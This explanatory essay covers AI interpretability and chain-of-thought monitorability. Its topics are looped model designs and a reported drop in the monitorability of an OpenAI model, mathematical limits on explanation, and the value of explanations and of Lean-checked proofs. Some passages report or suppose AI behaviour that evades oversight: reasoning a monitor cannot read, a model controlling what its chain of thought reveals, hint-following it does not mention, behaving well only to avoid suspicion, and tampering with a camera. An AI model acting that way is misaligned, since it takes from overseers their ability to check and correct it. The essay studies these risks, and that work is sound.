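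Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the method using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model. It sends each token through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it a depth of 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22. ByteDance's Ouro sends each token through 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

Loops can replace written steps because they let a result return to the lower layers without becoming text. The 1,000-step calculation needed ten passes through 100 layers and nine written intermediate results. If the model went through its layers twice before writing each token, it would need only five passes and four intermediate results. If it went through them ten times, it could do the whole calculation without writing any intermediate results.

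Experiments suggest that loops help with the same kinds of task as written reasoning. Raschka describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that lets users choose the number of rounds. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, mostly stopped improving after about eight rounds, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more. Loops reduce the need for text but don't remove it, and a looped model can still write a chain of thought.

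It is unclear how much of this applies to Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) states as fact that OpenAI used loops in part of the model. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses loops. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

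In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one pass. The arithmetic above supports him, because doubling a model's depth roughly halves the number of results it must write down. But Pachocki didn't say which layers repeat, if any do, or how many times. Outsiders also can't turn his statement into a number of layers, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

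He also wrote that monitorability is declining for reasons that don't depend on changes in design. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that such changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. That statement doesn't cover the other ability, solving problems without written steps. OpenAI's November study found that some design changes improve this ability, so loops could have contributed to the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. Better text prediction could also have caused it, and nobody outside OpenAI has the information to separate their effects.

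Raschka doubts that loops explain Astra's short chains of thought. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer tokens for the same result. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens at similar performance, and few people worry that Sol is much harder to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but a shorter chain of thought gives a monitor less evidence whatever the reason.

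Many critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

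### What it would cost to keep reasoning readable

Avoiding loops appears to require fairly little extra computation. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but *SMELT*, the best comparison that Raschka describes, found a much smaller benefit. It matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, number of parameters and memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. A developer who gave up loops would therefore need about 7% to 22% more training computation, compared with the 100 to 1,000 times as much that OpenAI's weight-sparse models require. However, the looped models in *SMELT* went through their middle layers only twice, so the study doesn't measure what a developer would lose by giving up many passes.

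Another option is to have models write out more of their reasoning. OpenAI's December 2025 tests found that a smaller model set to reason for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing overall. No smaller model could match the best models at their highest settings this way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Pachocki included "more verbose" chains of thought among the possible remedies for Astra. Extra text would help only if it contained the real reasons, and Astra's description of a sunlit desk shows that it might not.

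Holding back the underlying model would sacrifice the most usefulness. In November Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw its models develop transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their prediction loss fell below 0.8. A limit set at a higher loss would have ruled out some of the most useful abilities of 2026.

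Kaplan objects that prediction loss is a poor measure of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137). But the same figures are fairly good news for readability. OpenAI raised the score from 127 to 149 between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in text prediction, and o3 does much of its extra work in writing. A company that wanted to keep reasoning readable could look for more gains of this kind, as long as reinforcement learning didn't also teach the model to control what it writes.

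No company has much reason to accept these drawbacks alone. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants companies to agree on shared bounds for monitorability so that competition doesn't push them to make their models less and less monitorable, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, and it released Astra despite the decline it had measured.

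## Are there limits to explanation that no method can remove?

Better chips could make sparse models cheaper, and AI companies could agree to keep chains of thought readable. But some researchers argue that full explanation also faces mathematical obstacles that neither change could remove. Their theorems are mostly sound, so their relevance depends on what each one assumes about models and explanations.

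### Too few short descriptions

The simplest argument only requires counting. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer to each of 1,000 possible inputs. Its behaviour is then a list of 1,000 answers, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists. An exact description has to pick out one of them. One description has zero bits, two have one bit, four have two bits and so on, so the number shorter than k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

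The fraction of 2^K different models that can have an exact description shorter than k bits is therefore less than 2^(k−K). With K = 1,000 and k = 100, the fraction is below 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁷¹. A hundred bits is about 14 characters of plain text, so almost none of these models can be explained exactly in two words.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour, to prove that any explanation significantly shorter than that program must disagree with the model on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if a shorter program always agreed with the model, the original program would not be the shortest. The theorem holds even if the only disagreement is on a single input that nobody will ever use.

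Allowing explanations to be approximate doesn't help if the model is a random list. Suppose coin tosses decide the 1,000 answers. Any one explanation will be right about 500 times, and its chance of being right at least 750 times is below e⁻¹²⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁸⁰. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ explanations are shorter than 100 bits, so the chance that even one of them does this well is below 2⁻⁸⁰. Rao reasons in the same way but claims the result for explanations almost as long as the list. His proof doesn't support that claim, but the argument works for explanations this short.

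The argument therefore depends on treating a model as a random choice from all possible models, which trained networks are not. For a network that classifies black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, so a full list of its answers would not fit in the universe. But if the network has a billion 16-bit weights, 16 billion bits describe it exactly. By the counting argument, almost no possible classifier has a description that short, so every network that fits in a computer is an extreme exception. We can't determine by counting whether such a network also has a description short enough to read.

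An explanation can also cover only part of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotations has nine connections and covers every string of its type, but most of the rest of the model remains unexplained. Rao proves that explaining a model near one input is never harder than explaining it everywhere, because the general explanation also applies near that input.

### What a complete explanation has to contain

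In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) make an assumption about the task instead of assuming the model is random. They prove that four things can't all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They measure performance by surprise, −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y when the question is x. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one in eight has a surprise of three bits. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. The complexity of the answer, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Apart from some small terms, the theorem is

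surprise + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x).

This is because someone who has the explanation can recover the model's probabilities and use them to write the correct answer in a compressed code. An answer with a probability of one in eight, for example, takes three bits. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length is at least that of its shortest description.

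For example, suppose the correct answer is a list of 30 random ten-digit phone numbers, which contains about 1,000 bits of information. A model that has memorised the list has a surprise of almost zero bits, so a complete explanation of its answer needs about 1,000 bits, in effect because it has to include the numbers. A model that guesses every digit at random can be explained in one sentence, but its surprise is about 1,000 bits and it is useless.

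This is a conflict between usefulness and short explanations, but a mild one for a single answer. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the answer's length. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could search for a proof by trying every possible text in order, so a proof that took mathematicians a century to find may count as simple. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they leave out computing time. Their theorem is therefore more informative about what a model remembers than about how it reasons.

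The conflict is more serious for a description of the whole model. Suppose a model stores a million unrelated facts, each containing 20 bits of information. If we treat a million questions, one about each fact, as one long input, the theorem requires a complete explanation to contain about 20 million bits. That is nearly three million characters, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Nobody could keep it all in mind. But people use encyclopedias without memorising them, and someone who wants to know why the model gave one answer may need only one entry in the explanation.

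Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts that matter for each use. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't show how much an explanation has to leave out. It covers only complete faithfulness, and the authors leave partial faithfulness to future work. They also admit there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real task.

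### Questions that take too long to answer

Even if a short explanation exists, it may be too hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much computation it takes to answer four questions about a single decision. The models it studies take a list of yes-or-no facts and return yes or no.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
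|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts must change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| If some facts are missing, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The other labels refer to classes of hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are even harder.

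It is easy to find the smallest change that would reverse a linear model's decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least five points, where owning a home is worth four points, a steady job three and a savings account one. An applicant with a home and a job has seven points and is approved. We start by removing the fact that adds the most points, which is the home. That leaves three points, so one change is enough. In a network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so we can't find the smallest change by ranking the facts separately. If the network has 100 inputs and we allow up to ten changes, there are about 19 trillion combinations to consider.

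A person can follow every step of a decision tree and still have trouble finding the shortest reason for its decision. If the tree reaches a decision through 20 questions, the 20 answers together guarantee the result, but two of them might have been enough. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result is NP-complete, even for a single tree.

Barceló and colleagues also prove that, under a further assumption about hard problems, finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for ones with six.

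These results describe the worst case. The proofs rely on networks being able to represent known hard problems, including any circuit of logical operations. That flexibility is part of what makes networks powerful, but ordinary training may never produce the networks in the proofs. Computers also solve many large NP-complete problems, such as scheduling, because real cases have structure that a program can exploit. Approximate answers don't always help, though. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently estimate the answer to the counting question for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general.

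*Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to additive models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. All this work measures the computation needed to find an explanation, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it settles what people will find understandable.

### Would a different kind of system be easier to read?

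The table mostly supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than simpler models. John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher, rejects that view in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of its labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep. Replacing every label with a random string would leave the calculations unchanged, but a reader would have no idea what they were about.

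Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. A programmer can label a variable "tree", but checking that the variable reliably represents trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. He even thinks neural networks have an advantage, because their lack of labels makes our ignorance obvious.

The argument is strongest for variables that a system learns or calculates for itself. In Guide Labs' own example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label can mislead. The argument is weaker for small models that use tabular data. In Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests, "age" means age because someone enters the defendant's age in that column. Mistakes are possible, but checking a column is much easier than working out what an unlabelled neuron represents.

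A commenter on Wentworth's post agrees with his main point but finds the title too strong. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the first more interpretable. But at a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither system is interpretable in practice. The commenter suggests saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

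This version is easier to defend. If a task requires a system with billions of parts, replacing the neural network with a probabilistic model of the same size may not make it any easier to explain. The obstacle is then the system's size rather than deep learning, which is only the best-known way of building large systems. Gambhir and colleagues take a similar view of models in physics, comparing the readability of a model's structure to the length of its shortest description.

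### One number for each input

Many post-hoc methods explain large models by summarising each prediction in a few numbers. SHAP, for example, gives every input feature a number for its contribution. People often take a positive number to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

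Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. A "complete" method produces numbers that add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on some reference inputs, called the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a "linear" method gives each feature the same number it would get on its own. SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

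Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of $20,000. Both models give a score of 0.4 at the baseline and 0.6 to an applicant who earns $50,000. A method that satisfies completeness must attribute 0.2 to income in both cases. But the first model's score keeps rising with income, while the second's peaks at $40,000 and then falls. A small raise would therefore help the applicant with the first lender and hurt them with the second, which they couldn't learn from the attributions.

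The theorem generalises this example under two conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, with some of the baseline outside the range that the user is asking about. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it, which neural networks easily are. Then any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

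specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

For example, suppose a test is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when a raise would hurt. When a raise would help, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time. Someone could do equally well by ignoring the model and saying "hurt" at random 80% of the time.

Training might avoid such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features mattered. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables, but none clearly beat guessing on images. These mistakes could matter in medicine, where one group of researchers took values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility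 rules for clinical trials had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. But it also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, so part of the problem is scoring each feature separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler way to answer a specific question: run the model many times. The applicant could enter 20 different incomes and see how the score changes. For very small changes to the input, the gradient (the slope of the model's output) gives the right answer. The theorem therefore rules out a popular shortcut, but not other ways of answering the question.

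### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) presents a way to measure how well someone understands a model without asking people whether an explanation seems right. The method is to try to prove that the model is correct on at least a certain share of inputs. Running the model on every input is one such proof, but it takes a lot of computing and no understanding. Someone who knows how the model works can skip many cases, so a good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy very much.

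Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. At that rate, 40 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 30.

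| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use some knowledge of how the model works | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs much less computing because it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it must also be right on those with four different numbers. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, but the small remaining dependence on other factors lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. That guarantee is about 30 percentage points below the models' actual accuracy of 99.9%, because the explanation can't guarantee a correct answer in every case where the models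 give one. When a model matched the explanation more closely, proofs of the same length generally guaranteed a higher accuracy.

Most of the difficulty comes from small errors that follow no known pattern. If 100 parts of a model each differ from the explanation by 0.01, the differences add up to 1 when they all point the same way, but to only about 0.1 when they are independent. A proof has to allow for the worst case, which here is 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation, at least for humans, of why such errors don't build up.

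If they are right, large networks may never have short proofs of good performance. That would limit what anyone could guarantee, but researchers could still measure the errors and find that they mostly cancel out. Even a short proof may be unreadable, since a person can't follow two million operations. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs they examined didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

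### Explanations for computers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, hopes to define a formal kind of explanation less strict than a proof. Mathematicians already use informal arguments of this kind. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. But if primes were scattered at random, as densely as they really are, there would be infinitely many such pairs, and mathematicians generally find this convincing. ARC wants rules for such "heuristic" arguments that would treat errors as independent until someone finds a reason they aren't.

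ARC also conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. The behaviour of a network is a mathematical fact about its weights, so for a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find an explanation of about the same size. An explanation that long avoids the counting argument, but a person could not read it. Instead, a program would use it to estimate how often the model might do something catastrophic, or to notice when the model produced a normal-looking result for an unusual reason. One test would be whether the program could predict how much a chess-playing network's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing a number of games and counting the wins.

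A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that the plan will work. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them. Some of what a network does also has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of American history, so this has to count as a plain fact about its training data under the rules. But if "the model behaves well in tests" also counted as a plain fact, the rules would not expose a model that behaved well only to avoid suspicion.

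The search for explanations could also go too far. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's laws and never explain the model's dangerous behaviour. Explanations that refer to goals cause a different problem. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the explanation is that it is competent and its goal is for the security camera to show the diamond. That would be equally true whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the camera.

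ARC has since changed its plan and replied to some of these objections. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only if they concern the data. It would also prefer the simplest facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for a deeper explanation. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC plans to test it only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and it can't yet explain most of the tiny ones in *AlgZoo*. According to the former researcher, people at ARC usually give the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than the researcher's own estimate.

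## Does explaining a system make it more useful?

ARC wants explanations that a computer can use. Explanations that people can follow might have a different benefit, because someone who learns why a model's answers are good may get better at the task. Most ways of explaining deep learning use more computing power, reduce accuracy or take up researchers' time, and they would be easier to justify if they also made the systems more useful.

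### Teaching chess champions

Chess is a good place to test this because programs have long played better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

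AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search program that explores how the game might continue. To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a list of weights v that gives the score

v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

a higher value at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones, where z is the activity of one layer. Among the lists that did this, they chose the one with the smallest Σ|vᵢ|, which sets most weights to zero. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and its activity was (0.9, 0.4) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.4) in a worse one. The weights (1, 0) would give scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The second number is the same in both lines, so it gets no weight.

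Many of the resulting concepts apply to only one position or describe something players already know. The researchers therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also required that a concept be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both tests.

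Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

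Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can later give up the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

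The evidence is thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, based on their published counts. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge. A comparison group of champions who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made that comparison only with the AI student, which learned much more from the selected positions.

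It is also debatable whether anyone explained AlphaZero to the champions. The researchers showed them its moves but not the reasons for them, to avoid the errors that written explanations can introduce. Even the researchers found it hard to say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common, though they had used what they found inside the network to help choose the puzzles. But the scores measure how often the players predicted AlphaZero's move in a new position, so this was also a forward-simulation test, and the players did almost twice as well after the lessons.

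### Using a model as a microscope

An older proposal is to use a model only as a source of knowledge. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes this idea of Olah's, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah's example was Google Translate. A linguist might learn more from an interface to everything the system has picked up about language than from its translations. Olah called a system used in this way a "microscope AI".

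Hubinger set out the steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model to predict data they want to understand, such as medical records, and use interpretability tools to make sure it isn't optimising (searching for actions that would achieve a goal). They would then work out what the model had learned about the data and use it to make their own decisions. The approach is appealing for safety because the model never acts in the world.

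The proposal requires far better tools than anyone has. The tools would have to distinguish prediction from optimisation. AlphaZero, for example, wouldn't qualify as a microscope, because it searches for winning moves. But Hubinger doubts that a clear distinction exists. A model that predicts a skilled negotiator's next move may have to work out the negotiator's best move, which is a kind of optimisation. The tools would also have to detect optimisation before the model became able to deceive the people inspecting it.

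Reading out the knowledge would have to take little enough effort to compete with letting the model do the work. Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. They couldn't control a robot's hand or make thousands of small decisions an hour. Hubinger thought they might be good enough for a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, because a person can spend time on each one.

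People would also have to be able to learn the model's concepts. Olah expected these concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability, then alien as they surpassed it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across the layers of a single chess network with 270 million parameters. The early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people could learn with enough examples, as the champions did, or they may hold nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

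Extracting one finding at a time is more realistic. Rudin's team extracted a finding about differences between the left and right breasts from a mammogram network, then tested it outside that network by building a simple model around those differences. A radiologist can understand the finding in one sentence and look for such differences without the network, which makes it more useful than a set of puzzles that nobody can summarise. But this is one success, and researchers seldom publish cases where they found nothing new in a model, so it is hard to say how often this would work.

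### When a person makes the final decision

Most people who see an explanation are trying to make a specific decision rather than learn from the model. A doctor, for example, wants to know whether to accept a suggested diagnosis for a patient. People usually hope that the doctor and the model will catch each other's mistakes, and so do better together than either would alone.

Experiments have mostly not supported this hope. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, the combinations often fell short on decisions but were more promising on creative tasks. They did best where people alone outperformed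 the AI. The designer Josh Clark describes one of the failures in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024). An AI that looked for fake reviews was right 73% of the time by itself, and giving people the final say made the results worse.

This pattern will matter more as models improve, because there will be more tasks on which the AI does better alone. Clark thinks the results raise hard questions about the value of showing users an AI's logic and confidence, even though explanations could show people when to overrule it. The experiments are too old to show how people respond to the fluent reasoning of late-2026 models.

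A simple calculation shows why an explanation can fail to help. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A person accepts its right answers with probability a and its wrong answers with probability b, and gives the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice. The person's final answer is then right with probability

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The following invented figures are for a model that is right 80% of the time:

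| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 82.0% |
| Persuasive | 98% | 95% | 79.4% |
| Informative | 95% | 20% | 92.0% |

With no explanation, the person catches half of the model's mistakes and does slightly better than the model alone. The persuasive explanation makes every answer sound right, so the person catches only one mistake in 20. The informative explanation helps the person recognize wrong answers.

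Researchers running a trial could easily mistake a persuasive explanation for a good one. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, without an explanation, a sceptical person accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 66%. If a persuasive explanation raises those acceptance rates to 98% and 95%, their accuracy rises to about 79%, although they have become much worse at noticing errors. They would do slightly better, at 80%, by accepting every answer without reading it. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept the model's wrong answers.

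Language models can easily write persuasive explanations because they can argue for almost any answer. In Anthropic's hint experiments, a model that had switched to the hinted answer usually argued for it without mentioning the hint. A reader convinced by the argument would become more confident for reasons that had little to do with why the model chose that answer.

Practice might help people use explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that research on human–AI collaboration has paid too little attention to how people learn, and that people in such studies often can't adapt how they work with the AI. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, a system highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Someone would soon learn what the highlighting means if they found out after each decision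 whether the answer was right, but they couldn't learn it without that feedback.

An explanation can also help by giving people something to check. If a model flags a hotel review as fake and the explanation is that the review praises a rooftop pool the hotel doesn't have, a person can confirm in a minute that there is no pool. An explanation that the tone seems insincere would give them little to check. The missing pool is good evidence that the review is fake even if it played no part in the model's decision, so an explanation can be useful in this way without being faithful to the model.

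### Proofs that a computer can check

This goes furthest in mathematics, because a complete proof can be checked from beginning to end. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof as a program. The computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, so a finished proof must not contain "sorry". Quartz (2026) reports that there was no "sorry" in the proofs from an earlier release in August, in which GPT-6 Astra solved ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's staff helped to write the 249-page manuscript and translate the proofs into Lean, but the company says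 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model produced the mathematical arguments.

Checking formal proofs by computer makes an unreliable model much more useful without explaining anything about it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, propose formal proofs because language models make too many mistakes for mathematicians to rely on their ordinary proofs. After trying an internal model on ten research problems in February, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be valuable if a computer rejects the failures, which saves an expert the slow work of reading all ten proofs.

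But mathematicians may not understand the idea behind a proof, even after it has been checked. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which concludes that such a flow can break down in finite time. If the proof is correct, it settles the question. Mathematicians would also like to know what makes the flow break down, so they could look for the same mechanism in other equations.

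One group of mathematicians verified a language model's proof in Lean on 22 August, then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. One of them called the first version they received the most horrendous proof they had ever read. The group verified the proof well before they understood it, which is the reverse of how mathematicians usually work.

Even a very clear proof shows only why the theorem is true. It doesn't show why the model tried this approach, how many others it abandoned, or what sort of problem it would fail to solve. Someone who only wants the theorem doesn't need to know any of this, but a company deciding whether to rely on the model for its next research project does.

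Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean will then accept a one-line proof, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1). People therefore still have to read the theorem and its definitions carefully, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. They also have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs in the ordinary way, and OpenAI warns that those may contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published material put limits on OpenAI's claim that were not in the original announcement. Quanta Magazine said the result could be the most important proof by an AI so far, but only if it survives further scrutiny.

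### Tasks with and without a checker

Checking can replace explanation when people can define a right answer exactly and test an answer more easily than they can find one. If a model gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply the two numbers. A school can confirm that a model's timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. In both cases, people can check the answer without knowing how the model produced it or how well the model does on other problems.

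Tests check only part of what makes software useful. They show that a program gives the right output for the inputs someone thought to try, but they may not reveal that it also stores passwords where anyone can read them, or that its code will be too hard to modify later. METR found that models succeed less often when judges assess their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, and problems that tests miss are one reason.

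The only check on a forecast is the model's track record. A thousand predictions of rain can show that a model is right 90% of the time, but not whether it is right about tomorrow, and that rate may not hold if the climate changes. A record can also measure the wrong thing. The model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk would have passed a test against the hospital's records, because those patients had died less often. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the model's risk estimates would have given a doctor a reason to object, making the system safer to use in a way that no test on those records could.

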